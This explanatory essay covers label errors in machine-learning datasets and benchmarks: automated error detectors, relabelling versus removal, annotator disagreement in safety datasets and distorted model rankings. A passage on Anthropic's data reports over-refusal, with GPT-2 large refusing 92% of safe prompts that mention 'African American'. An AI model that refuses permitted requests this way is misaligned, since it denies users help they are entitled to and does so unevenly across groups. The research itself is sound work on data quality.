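Nguyen and colleagues compared Docta with their own method, Relabeler, which did better in most settings. They report that on the code dataset Relabeler had a precision of 33% and reduced errors from 20% to 19.85%. That dataset has two classes, so these figures can't both be right under the paper's definition of precision, and the comparison needs some caution. Docta's figures for the two-class datasets don't have this problem.

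Error rates of 20% and 40% are also higher than most estimates for the conversation datasets, and precision tends to fall when errors are rare. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) measured this for Cleanlab, a program based on confident learning. When the error rate dropped from 40% to 5%, Cleanlab's precision fell from 72.4% to 52.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.9% to 25.4% on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs. A method that safely corrects a very noisy dataset may therefore damage a fairly clean one.

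A second paper from the same group uses more realistic errors. For Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, the errors came from automatic labelling methods, including a language model, and from Clothing1M. Docta's ranking method lowered the error rate in 15 of 18 settings and raised it in three. All three were text datasets:

| Dataset and source of labels | Errors before | Errors after |
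|---|---|---|
| AG News, language model | 19.0% | 21.9% |
| Yahoo! Answers, language model | 40.0% | 48.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, trained classifier | 47.1% | 48.4% |

The program made both text datasets worse when a language model had labeled them. A language model may mislabel most texts on a subject in the same way. The few correct labels then look like exceptions, and the program changes them to match the rest. This is a concern for any safety dataset labeled by a language model.

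Fewer errors didn't always lead to a better model either. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same small classifier on each version of the data and tested it on clean labels. Training on Docta's changed labels improved the score in ten settings and lowered it in eight, including five where the error rate had fallen. On a set of medical images, Docta and the paper's own method, CANOLA, both left 14.8% of the labels wrong, but the classifier trained on Docta's labels had an F1 score of 87.1%, compared with 82.7% for CANOLA's. The effect on the model seems to depend on which errors remain as well as how many.

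### Removing flagged items

*Confident Learning* (2019) describes removing the likely errors, instead of changing their labels, and training on the rest. Removal lowers the error rate whenever the flags' precision is higher than the dataset's error rate, which is a much easier condition to meet than the 50% precision needed when labels are changed. For example, removing the flagged toxicity comments would lower the estimated error rate from 20.0% to 18.9%, whereas changing their labels would raise it to 20.8%. However, 585 of every 1,000 comments removed would have correct labels, and many of them may be unusual examples that a model could learn from.

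Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared both treatments on preference data, in which each item is a pair of responses and the label records which one is better. They tested 13 ways of cleaning. In one, six public reward models vote, and a pair counts as mislabelled if more than half of them prefer the rejected response. Yeh and Li then either removed those pairs or swapped their labels, trained Llama 3 8B on the result, and had another reward model score its answers:

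| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs removed | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged pairs gave a higher average score than swapping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons, across the five methods tested with both treatments. This is to be expected, because swapping a correctly labeled pair trains the model on the opposite preference, while removing it only loses the example.

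Some of the results are hard to explain. When Yeh and Li removed only the SafeRLHF pairs that all six models voted against, the score fell to 3.27, far below the score without cleaning, even though removing a larger set that included those pairs had raised it to 8.48. Individual scores may therefore be unstable. Reward models also both chose the pairs and scored the answers, which could favour this kind of cleaning. However, GPT-4o, used as a separate judge, also preferred removal to swapping for pairs flagged by majority vote on all four datasets.

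Removing flagged items doesn't always help. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested removal on a model that predicts which apps Google will take down. It measured the AUC, the chance that the model ranks an app that was taken down above one that stayed. Removing the 7,598 apps that three detectors all flagged, under 1% of the data, lowered the AUC by 0.0003. Removing a larger group flagged by one detector lowered it by 0.0232. Flipping labels didn't help either. The paper attributes the losses to useful items being removed along with the errors. It also notes that the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, so the test may hide some of the benefit of cleaning.

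### Giving flagged items less influence

A developer can also keep a doubtful item but give it less weight in training. A weight of 1 leaves its influence unchanged, and a weight of 0 amounts to removing it. CANOLA takes a related approach using *soft labels*, which divide an item between the classes. After each round, the new label is a weighted average of the old one and a model's prediction. Suppose a text is labelled "safe", the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6, and the prediction has a weight of 0.8 in the average. The new label is 48% "unsafe", so a mild disagreement isn't enough to reverse the label in a single round.

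Soft changes seem to remove more label errors than outright ones. On a set of satellite and aerial photographs with 35.9% wrong labels, Nguyen and colleagues reduced the error rate to 28.7% with outright changes and to 21.2% with soft ones. The difference was smaller on AG News, where the error rate was 17.2% with outright changes and 16.3% with soft ones.

They also tested DivideMix, which separates likely clean items from doubtful ones during training and guesses softer labels for the doubtful ones. In all six settings with language-model labels or Clothing1M, it produced a better classifier than the one trained on Docta's changed labels. With labels from a trained classifier, which had fewer errors in most of the datasets, the results were mixed. These methods help only with training, since a benchmark still needs a definite answer for each item.

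### Sending flagged items to a person

Review is the safest choice when precision is uncertain. If reviewers misjudge a share r of the flagged items, accuracy rises by f × (p − r), so review helps as long as the reviewers are wrong less often than the flagged labels. For toxicity, perfect reviewers would raise accuracy by about 2 points, whereas automatic changes would lower it by 0.8. At Jigsaw's price of 1.5 cents per judgement, one judgement on each of the roughly 96,400 flagged comments would cost about $1,450, and three on each would cost about $4,340. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) similarly concentrates on finding errors for people to fix, because correcting a whole dataset by algorithm is difficult.

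A developer who can't review every flag can check a random 100 for each direction of label change before deciding whether to automate it. If reviewers confirm 60 of the 100, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 50% to 70%, so with fewer confirmations it would be unclear whether automatic changes help. For toxicity, the 75% precision on changes to "non-toxic" has an interval of about 67% to 84%, which is high enough to make those changes automatically, but a person would have to review changes to "toxic".

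## When a label is disputed and not wrong

The methods so far assume that each item has one true label. That's reasonable when an annotator has clicked the wrong button, but less so when careful people read the same text and disagree. A recipe website that asks annotators to label each recipe "vegetarian" or "not vegetarian" could encounter both cases.

| Source of the dispute | Example | Score from a neighbour vote |
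|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator accidentally clicks "not vegetarian" for a lentil soup | Low, because other lentil soups have the right label |
| Misread rule | The rule allows eggs, but one annotator rejects every omelette | Low if other people labelled most of the omelettes, high if this annotator did |
| Vague rule | The rule doesn't cover cheese made with rennet from calves' stomachs | Lower for whichever label is less common |
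| Difference of policy | A second website, which counts fish as vegetarian, adds its recipes | Low for fish recipes from the smaller collection, normal in either collection alone |
| Lasting disagreement | The website also asks whether a curry is too spicy for a family meal | Low for the minority view |

Only the slip and the misread rule are label errors in the sense used so far. The cheese has no true label until someone completes the rule, and the label on a fish recipe can be right under one website's policy and wrong under the other's. With the curry, people can understand the question, taste the same dish and still give different answers. All five cases can produce a low score, so a reviewer can't tell the kind of dispute from the score.

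Checking by hand doesn't solve this either. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain kind of curry too spicy, and one randomly chosen person labels each recipe. A second randomly chosen person would then disagree with the first on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of these recipes. If a tenth of the dataset is like this, a careful reviewer would find an apparent error rate of nearly 5% even if nobody had made a mistake. The earlier estimate that 20% of toxicity labels are wrong may include many disputes of this kind.

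### Corrections that a reader could reject

Some of the label errors listed in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* are open to dispute. In one example from SafeRLHF, a user asks how vaccines cause autism in children. The assistant says that vaccines can contribute to autism in some cases, describes how preservatives might do this, and ends by saying that there is no proven evidence of a causal link. Annotators had labelled the answer "unsafe", and the program changed the label to "safe".

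There's a good case for the original label. Most of the answer explains a false claim as if it were true, and a worried parent could easily remember the explanation and forget the correction at the end. The new label is defensible because the answer does include that correction and doesn't tell anyone to do anything dangerous. Which label is right depends largely on whether the policy covers misinformation. If it does, the program probably replaced a right label with a wrong one.

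The program made the opposite change to a BeaverTails exchange in which a user asks for the best tool for picking a lock and the assistant describes a typical set of tools in general terms. Annotators had labelled this "safe", which is easy to defend, since locksmiths and hobbyists use these tools and the answer wouldn't be enough to open a particular door. A stricter policy might still prohibit any help with opening locks, because the assistant can't know who is asking.

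The program's changes don't seem to follow one policy. In the same dataset, it changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe" on an answer that gives basic steps for siphoning petrol. Siphoning petrol and picking locks are both useful to owners and thieves, and the petrol answer is, if anything, more practical than the lock-picking one. As with the question about the boss's safe, the neighbour vote may have reflected the topic more than the content of the answer.

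The flagged pairs from Anthropic Harmless include even less clear cases. In one, a user asks whom they can steal money from. The first reply says that stealing isn't a good idea and earning money is better, and the second says that nobody may take money without permission. The raters marked the second reply as more harmful, and the program chose the first. Both replies refuse, so neither ranking seems clearly wrong. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ranking two harmful or two safe conversations can be subjective.

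They also attribute some label errors to inconsistency between annotators, some of whom call a post harmful only if it contains explicitly offensive words, while others include milder trolling. That is fair if a written rule establishes which group is right. Without such a rule, the program applies the standard of whichever group labelled more of the neighbouring posts.

### Disputes created by the conversion

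Some disputes arise when raters' votes are converted into labels. In Civil Comments, for example, the cut-off is 0.3 for toxicity but 0.1 for threats, so a comment that two raters in ten call toxic and two in ten call a threat is labelled a threat but not toxic.

The lower cut-off also lets a single rater label a comment "harmful" when the comment has fewer than ten raters, since one vote out of nine is 0.11. If each rater accidentally marks one harmless comment in a hundred as a threat, and each comment has five raters, about 5% of harmless comments would be labelled threats. A majority vote would remove nearly all of these errors, but it would also discard real threats that only a minority of raters noticed.

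The conversion of Anthropic Harmless changed the question by splitting pairs of replies and labeling the less harmful reply in each pair "harmless". Anthropic's crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies and then chosen the more harmful of two. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined what the crowdworkers had preferred. They first read 400 conversations to develop three categories, then applied them to a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 preferred conversations:

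| Category | Description | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The assistant refuses for safety reasons or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | The reply is harmless only because the assistant fails, for example by misunderstanding the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful | The assistant answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

With 4,200 conversations, the sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. The labelling adds more uncertainty. The authors did it themselves and read each conversation once, so the audit doesn't measure how often a second reader would agree. The line between "acceptable" and "unhelpful" seems especially easy to dispute.

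The audit didn't challenge the crowdworkers' understanding of harm. Its result is compatible with every ranking being right, because a rater shown two harmful replies can correctly choose the less harmful one. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", since someone using the data may think the rater picked a good reply.

Half of the split conversations are labelled "harmless". If 43.7% of those are harmful, the split makes roughly 22% of all the labels wrong, even if every pair is ranked correctly. Pairs with two harmless replies would add more errors, because one of the two is still labelled "harmful". The true error rate could therefore be well above the 15.11% that the program flagged.

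### Three error rates for Anthropic Harmless

The three flag rates mentioned earlier for this dataset don't all count the same thing:

| Source | What counts as one item | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Main text of the paper | One conversation, or its last reply alone | 15.11% |
| Appendix of the paper | A pair, with a label for which conversation is more harmful | 5.4% |
| Description of the software | A pair | 28% (11,959 of 42,537) |

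The first and last rates may be nearly the same finding in different units. If the program changed both labels in the 484 pairs that the description of *Docta* lists as reversed, and one label in each of the other 11,475 flagged pairs, it changed 12,443 of the 85,074 labels. That is 14.6%, close to 15.11%. This is a guess about how the software counts, and the paper's version of the dataset also includes the separate last replies.

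If the guess is right, the program gave both conversations the same label in about 96% of the flagged pairs. These matching labels don't contradict the crowdworkers, who never said that one of the two was harmless. Only the 484 reversed pairs, 1.1% of the total, would contradict them.

The 5.4% rate comes closest to an error rate for the crowdworkers, because it uses the question they answered. But it amounts to about 2,300 pairs, nearly five times the number of reversed pairs, and it includes disputes like the one about stealing money. None of the three rates reliably measures how often the crowdworkers ranked a pair wrongly.

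### Bias that looks like agreement

A neighbour vote works best when errors are scattered. Suppose a dataset includes 1,000 friendly messages in a dialect that most annotators don't know. Annotators who don't know it label 900 of the messages "toxic", and those who do correctly label the other 100 "non-toxic". On average, nine of a message's ten neighbours are labelled "toxic", so a typical wrong label scores 0.99 and a typical correct one 0.11.

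The program would flag the correct labels. If it also changed them, every label in the group would be wrong, and the estimated credibility would rise because the neighbours would then agree perfectly. The method fails because most of these messages are mislabelled in the same way, even though they satisfy clusterability by sharing a true label.

There's evidence that biases of this kind affect real data. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Halevy and co-authors on how bias against African American English spreads from annotations into hate-speech detectors. It also cites Goyal and co-authors, who found statistically significant differences between toxicity ratings by African American and LGBTQ raters and those by raters in neither group. Neither study tested a neighbour vote, so how often it would flag the better-informed labels is an open question.

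The vote can also work in a minority's favour. One Civil Comments post accuses Muslims of lying as a religious duty. Annotators had labelled it "non-toxic", and the program changed the label to "toxic", presumably because other annotators had recognised the same stereotype in similar posts. The vote spreads the most common judgement in the neighbourhood, so its effect on a group depends on how most annotators treated that group.

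A dataset can also be biased without containing any wrong labels. Anthropic's data has a "helpful" portion, with ordinary requests for advice, and a "harmless" portion, with attempts to provoke the chatbot. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless portion, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful one. They trained three older models on the data, and one of them, GPT-2 large, refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" but 20% of those containing "older".

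To test whether the group words were responsible, they removed every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 such words. On a separate set of safe prompts, refusals fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for GPT-2 and from 26.0% to 21.4% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia, from 16.0% to 17.2%. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement may come from the models refusing less in general. Still, the results suggest a model can learn a harmful association from examples a label checker would have no reason to flag.

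### How much careful raters disagree

Most datasets have too few ratings per item to show whether a dissenting label is a slip or a widely held view. Aroyo and colleagues built DICES to have enough. Its two sets contain conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot:

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters | 123 in the US | 173 in the US and India |
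| Ratings per conversation | 123 | 60 to 70 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 19 | 13 |

For DICES-350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of age group and race or ethnicity. Each rater answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". After the researchers removed the 19 unreliable raters, just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

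Trust and safety experts also labeled the same conversations, with one expert making each label and five verifying it. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of the conversations. Only the experts said "unsafe" in 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd's majority did in 4%.

The experts seem to have applied a stricter standard, which is plausible, since they also write the guidelines for raters. Too few raters can't explain the disagreement, because a majority among 104 people is quite stable. If 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe, a panel of three would produce an "unsafe" majority about 35% of the time, and a panel of 104 less than 2% of the time. Random mistakes would also be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. The conversations were chosen to be provocative and to include many unsafe ones, so disagreement is probably lower in ordinary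 conversations.

Whether the crowd was wrong about a third of these conversations depends on what the label is meant to record. The experts' label is better if the purpose is to record what the company's policy prohibits, but the crowd's label is almost by definition the true one if the purpose is to record what users find unsafe.

DICES also shows how to look for careless raters without penalising dissent. The researchers removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. A check based on agreement with the majority could have removed attentive people with unusual views. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is still needed to separate sincere disagreement from mistakes, poor task design and low-quality items. For example, because one "yes" makes a verdict "unsafe", a rater who clicked "yes" by accident on 1% of the questions would call about 15% of safe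 conversations unsafe.

### Keeping the full range of ratings

One response to this disagreement is to record how the ratings were split instead of reducing them to a single label. If 40 of 104 raters call a conversation unsafe, the dataset records 38%, along with who the raters were. Users can then apply their own cut-off or look at one group's ratings separately. Civil Comments already records such shares, although the conversion to two classes discards them.

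The shares of raters who chose each label can also be used to test models. *SimBench* (2025), which measures how well language models simulate human behaviour, uses the DICES-990 ratings as one of its targets. A model that gives an 80% chance of "unsafe" for a conversation that about half the raters found unsafe is overconfident, whichever label has the majority.

The main drawback of recording the shares is the time it takes. The median time per rating in DICES-350 was two minutes, so the 36,400 usable ratings represent roughly 1,200 hours of work for only 350 conversations. At that rate, the 300,000 exchanges in BeaverTails would take about a million hours. Someone also still has to choose a cut-off that determines what a filter does with a text that 38% of people find unsafe, and the shares include careless answers.

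### Fixing a written policy

The alternative is to write the policy down and label each item by whether it breaks a particular rule. An annotator's personal view of harm then matters less, and the same text can correctly have different labels in two countries with different rules.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, built a benchmark of 51,000 items. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines in 13 language settings, and language models then wrote queries and responses that follow or break those rules. Five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen-3.5 Plus, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2) read each item with its rule and judged whether the item violated it. The benchmark includes only items that at least four of the models agreed were "safe" or "unsafe". Zhao and colleagues state that the labels show whether an item is consistent with the stated rules,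 not whether a company has met its legal obligations.

This is an improvement for disputes about policy, because someone who objects to a label can point to the rule and argue about its wording or whether it applies. It works less well when the rule is vague, and the filter hides some of those cases by removing items on which the five models split 3–2 between the two labels. These are likely to include many items where the rule is unclear or reasonable readers differ. The benchmark's responses are meant to be borderline, yet the filter removes some of the most borderline ones.

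It doesn't remove all of them, though. The table assumes that the five models judge independently and always choose one of the two labels:

| Chance that a model calls the item "unsafe" | Chance that the filter keeps the item |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 50% | 38% |

An item on which the models are evenly divided still has a 38% chance of staying in the benchmark with a label that looks like a clear consensus. An error that all five models share passes the filter, while a correct label that only three support does not. The filter is therefore better at removing visible disagreement than errors. Keeping the 3–2 items in a separate set, with their votes, would show users where the rules are hard to apply.

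Zhao and colleagues also compared their labels with human judgements. For each language, they sampled 20 items of each of four types and had ten people annotate every item. Average agreement with the benchmark's labels was 81.6%. About eight people in ten may have accepted nearly every label, which would be ordinary disagreement about mostly sound labels. Or everyone may have accepted the same four fifths or so of the labels and rejected the rest, in which case nearly one label in five would need another look. Both cases give the same average, so distinguishing them requires the votes on each item, even for a benchmark built on written rules.

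## How label errors distort benchmark results

When a benchmark item is wrongly labelled, a model loses a point for answering correctly and gains one for giving the same wrong answer as the label. The distortion depends on how accurate the models are and on whether their mistakes fall on the wrongly labelled items.

Suppose that a benchmark has two classes, that a share e of its labels are wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with a model's own. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so with a true accuracy of t,

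measured accuracy = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = e + t(1 − 2e).

The gap between two models therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. At an error rate e of 6.16%, the average share of labels that Zhu and colleagues' program flagged, models with true accuracies of 98% and 95% score 92.1% and 89.5%. The gap falls from 3 points to 2.6, but the better model still leads.

The same error rate matters much more for strong models than for weak ones:

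| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent mistakes that are label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.5% | 13% |
| 90% | 85.1% | 37% |
| 95% | 89.5% | 56% |
| 98% | 92.1% | 76% |

A developer reading through the 70% model's failures will mostly find real mistakes, but three in four of the 98% model's failures are label errors.

When few of the texts in a safety benchmark are harmful, even a small label error rate can distort the results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts are harmful, and annotators labelled all 50 correctly but also marked 19 of the harmless texts (2%) as harmful. Only 1.9% of the labels are wrong, but a perfect filter would appear to catch just 50 of 69 harmful texts, or 72%.

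### Mistakes that match the wrong labels

The order of two models can change if their mistakes coincide with label errors to different degrees. Let m be a model's true error rate and s the share of items on which both the model and the label are wrong. With two classes,

measured accuracy = 1 − e − m + 2s.

If every mistake of the 95% model matches a wrong label, s is 5%, and the model scores 1 − 0.0616 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 98.8%. That is more than six points above the 98% model, and also above a perfect model, which would score 93.8%. The order can change with much less overlap. If the 98% model's errors are unrelated to the label errors, the 95% model overtakes it once about a third of the 95% model's mistakes match wrong labels.

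This matters in practice because the leading models on many benchmarks are only about a point apart. Models trained on labels from the same annotators who labelled the test set are also likely to learn those annotators' mistakes. This risk applies to a safety filter fine-tuned on one part of BeaverTails and tested on another, and it applied to the reward model in Land and Bikel's audit that agreed unusually often with doubtful labels.

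### ImageNet, labelled again from scratch

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* provided early evidence that label errors affect rankings. Gema and co-authors later had experts re-annotate questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. Models' scores changed on the corrected version, MMLU-Redux.

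In a much larger audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The annotators weren't specialists in the animals and objects shown, but they studied each class before labelling it and could consult model suggestions. They could also give an image several labels, because a third of the images show objects from more than one class.

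About 12% of the original ImageNet labels were wrong. In 8.3% of the images, the original label isn't among the new ones, and another 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet class. The earlier estimate of 6% was based only on flagged images and missed about half of these errors. The revised estimate of nearly 20% now looks too high, and the experts who produced it may have applied a stricter standard than annotators who could accept several labels for one image.

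Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against both sets of labels, leaving out the images with no valid class. The table shows eight of the models, with their ranks among all ten.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1 → 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 2 → 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3 → 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 4 → 3 |
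| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5 → 7 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6 → 4 |
| SigLIP | 84.9% | 87.9% | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 8 → 8 |

The top models kept their ranks, but the order changed among the mid-ranked models, whose scores are close together. Part of each gain comes from more generous scoring, since a model now gets the point for naming any valid object.

EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, gained almost nothing. Its published scores imply that it gave the original, wrong label for at least a third of the images on which the old and new labels conflict. With a thousand classes, this is unlikely to be chance. Some of these matches may be confusions between similar species that the model and the annotators made independently. But on conflicting images with only one valid label, EVA-02 was right 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%, although EVA-02 was far more accurate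 where the old label was right. We would expect this pattern if EVA-02 had learned some of the annotators' errors.

The new labels aren't final either. In an earlier case study of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the team's annotators, the annotators accepted the model's answer about half the time. A second round of checks is still under way.

An audit on this scale can also help estimate label errors in related benchmarks with little extra work. Volkov and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer for an ImageNet image, that answer differed from the new label 4.7% of the time. On ImageNetV2, a later collection of photographs, 11.2% of 6,801 shared answers differed from the benchmark's labels. If the two models agree on a wrong answer equally often in both collections, at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images are mislabeled. That assumption is less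 reliable for collections chosen to be difficult for models.

### Audits that start from a model's failures

Most audits are less thorough and have people review only the items where a model's answer differs from the label. This finds label errors efficiently, but it can bias the corrected scores. In the extreme example above, the 95% model disagrees with the label on only 1.16% of the items, and in each case the label is wrong. If reviewers checked and corrected just those labels, the model would score 100%, because all its real mistakes would still match incorrect labels.

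In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) looked for label errors in a benchmark of 4,917 words in context. The task is to choose the dictionary sense that a word has in its sentence, such as the "bank" of a river or the "bank" that lends money. Other researchers had already corrected the labels in 2022. Philippov and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in eight configurations and flagged the 363 items on which at least six disagreed with the label. Three professional lexicographers then judged each flagged item independently, without knowing which sense was the current label.

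At least two of the lexicographers agreed on a new label for 211 of the 363 flagged items and confirmed the old one for 96. The remaining 56 were removed because the reviewers couldn't answer or chose three different senses. The flags were a good guide to doubtful items, but they don't give an error rate for the benchmark. The 211 corrections amount to 4.3% of the benchmark, and nobody reviewed the other 4,554 labels. Five model families outside the flagging panel unanimously disagreed with only 0.35% of those labels. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison can't reveal errors that all five share.

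Philippov and colleagues scored the same stored answers against three versions of the labels:

| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system, led under the original labels but fell to sixth of the eleven systems tested under the corrected ones. Most of that drop came with the 2022 corrections, which didn't depend on GPT-5.5's flags.

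The order of the top three models is less certain. GPT-5.5 was slightly behind the other two under the 2022 labels and moved ahead only after corrections to labels that were flagged because it disagreed with them. Claude Fable 5, released after the flagging, gained nearly as much, so the corrections don't simply reproduce GPT-5.5's answers. Philippov and colleagues treat the three as tied, which seems right.

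Physics benchmarks changed even more. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues recruited faculty and graduate researchers to audit six of them. For four, the physicists reviewed only the questions on which graders had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. In three of those four, they attributed 4 of 152 apparent failures to the model.

The grading program caused many of the other failures. On one PHYBench question, it gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6), which equals the recorded answer, √6P/18. After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's PHYBench score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, moving it from last to first of three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the previous leader, rose from 46.5% to 89.9%.

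That reversal has several possible causes. Ansari and colleagues changed the grader and removed 13 flawed questions, which they had found through GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, so a flawed question that only Gemini failed would have stayed in the benchmark. The audit gives strong reason to believe the old scores were far too low, but a 0.3-point lead after this kind of selection is weak evidence of which model is better at physics.

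### Broken tasks and faulty tests

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audits SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change real software and tests decide whether they succeeded. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but this estimate excludes any faults the filter missed, because no one reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks.

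These faults go beyond wrong labels. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, so they reject good solutions. Others check too little and accept incomplete ones. Some descriptions leave out requirements or point to the wrong behaviour. The formulas above still apply if e counts every task with an unreliable verdict, but these errors may be mostly in one direction.

The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, but the engineers judged only 65.9% to be free of serious faults, and another 9.4% had tests that were too weak. A model that passed all of those would score 75.3%, so the best model must have passed at least 5% of the tasks despite some other serious fault. It may have guessed the missing requirements, or the original code may have been in its training data, in which case the score partly measures memory. In a comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post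 on the forum LessWrong, someone who audited the whole set reported that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, for similar reasons. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

Automated error flags can be compared with a later correction in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

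Even if every flag was right, the first pass missed about a fifth of the problems that needed attention, though some of the missed problems may have had less serious errors. The answers are usually numbers or formulas, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong one by chance. If all 147 faults had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored about 58%.

### Human audits of safety benchmarks

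Comparable audits of safety benchmarks seem to be rare. Most published checks are smaller, come from the dataset's own makers, or measure something slightly different.

*ATBench* is the clearest exception to partial coverage, because graduate students with experience in agent safety audited all of it. They changed five verdicts, four of them from "unsafe" to "safe". At the 0.5% error rate they found, random errors would reduce a 3-point gap by only 0.03 points. But they changed a label only when the record didn't adequately support it, which probably left borderline labels in place. The audit was also part of building the benchmark, so it isn't an independent test of the result.

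*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which introduces a safety dataset that includes images, reports checking 1,500 images, 1,500 requests and 1,500 responses across 15 categories of harm and judging 94.3% correct. The dataset's finer scale of five risk levels was harder to confirm. When annotators compared items in pairs, their agreement on which pairs had the same level of risk was 67.6%.

Outside annotators can disagree with many of a dataset's safety labels. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares new human judgements with the original labels of prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training and testing safety filters. The judgements matched the labels on 72.5% of the prompts. The annotators judged 15.2% of the prompts harmful despite a "safe" label, and 12.3% safe despite a "harmful" label. If every disagreement were a random label error, a true 3-point gap between two filters would shrink to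 about 1.4 points on the benchmark. But many of the disagreements may be differences of judgement, especially as the comparison counts "uncertain" answers as "safe" or "harmful".

Correct labels can also distort results when a benchmark uses them to score a different task. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 1,050 prompts paired with model responses. Two people judged whether each exchange was harmful and agreed on 93%, but the prompt labels matched one person's judgments on only 61% of exchanges and the other's on 57%. Most of the mismatches were malicious prompts that had received safe responses. The prompt labels may all be correct, but if a benchmark used them to score a filter that judged every exchange correctly, the filter would look barely better than chance.

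### Reporting a benchmark's label quality

A benchmark's makers could give users most of what they need in five steps:

1. State the labelling rule. It should make clear whether the label describes the prompt, the response or the whole conversation, and what happens when careful annotators disagree.

2. Describe the sampling design. Readers need to know how the audited items were chosen, who reviewed them and whether the reviewers saw the existing labels or a model's suggestions. The sample should include items on which the models agree with the label. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that their random sample of database questions had a similar mix of difficulty levels and databases to the full set.

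3. Give the error rate with an interval, separately for each class if possible. If reviewers find 15 wrong labels among 300 random items, the rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 8%. Disputed items, unclear tasks and grading faults need their own counts, because each calls for a different repair.

4. Publish a label score for every item, along with the method and any models that produced it. A user who wants to test one of those models can then see which doubtful items it helped to select. Philippov and colleagues also released each reviewer's choice and froze the corrected labels as a numbered version, so others can trace any change.

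5. Report results with and without the doubtful items, and with corrected labels where reviewers could settle on one. Removing items isn't enough. In the extreme example above, removing every wrongly labelled item would leave the 95% model with a score of 100% and the 98% model with about 98%, because all the weaker model's mistakes were on the removed items. Correcting the labels would restore the true order. If two models change places between these versions, the benchmark doesn't support a ranking of one above the other.
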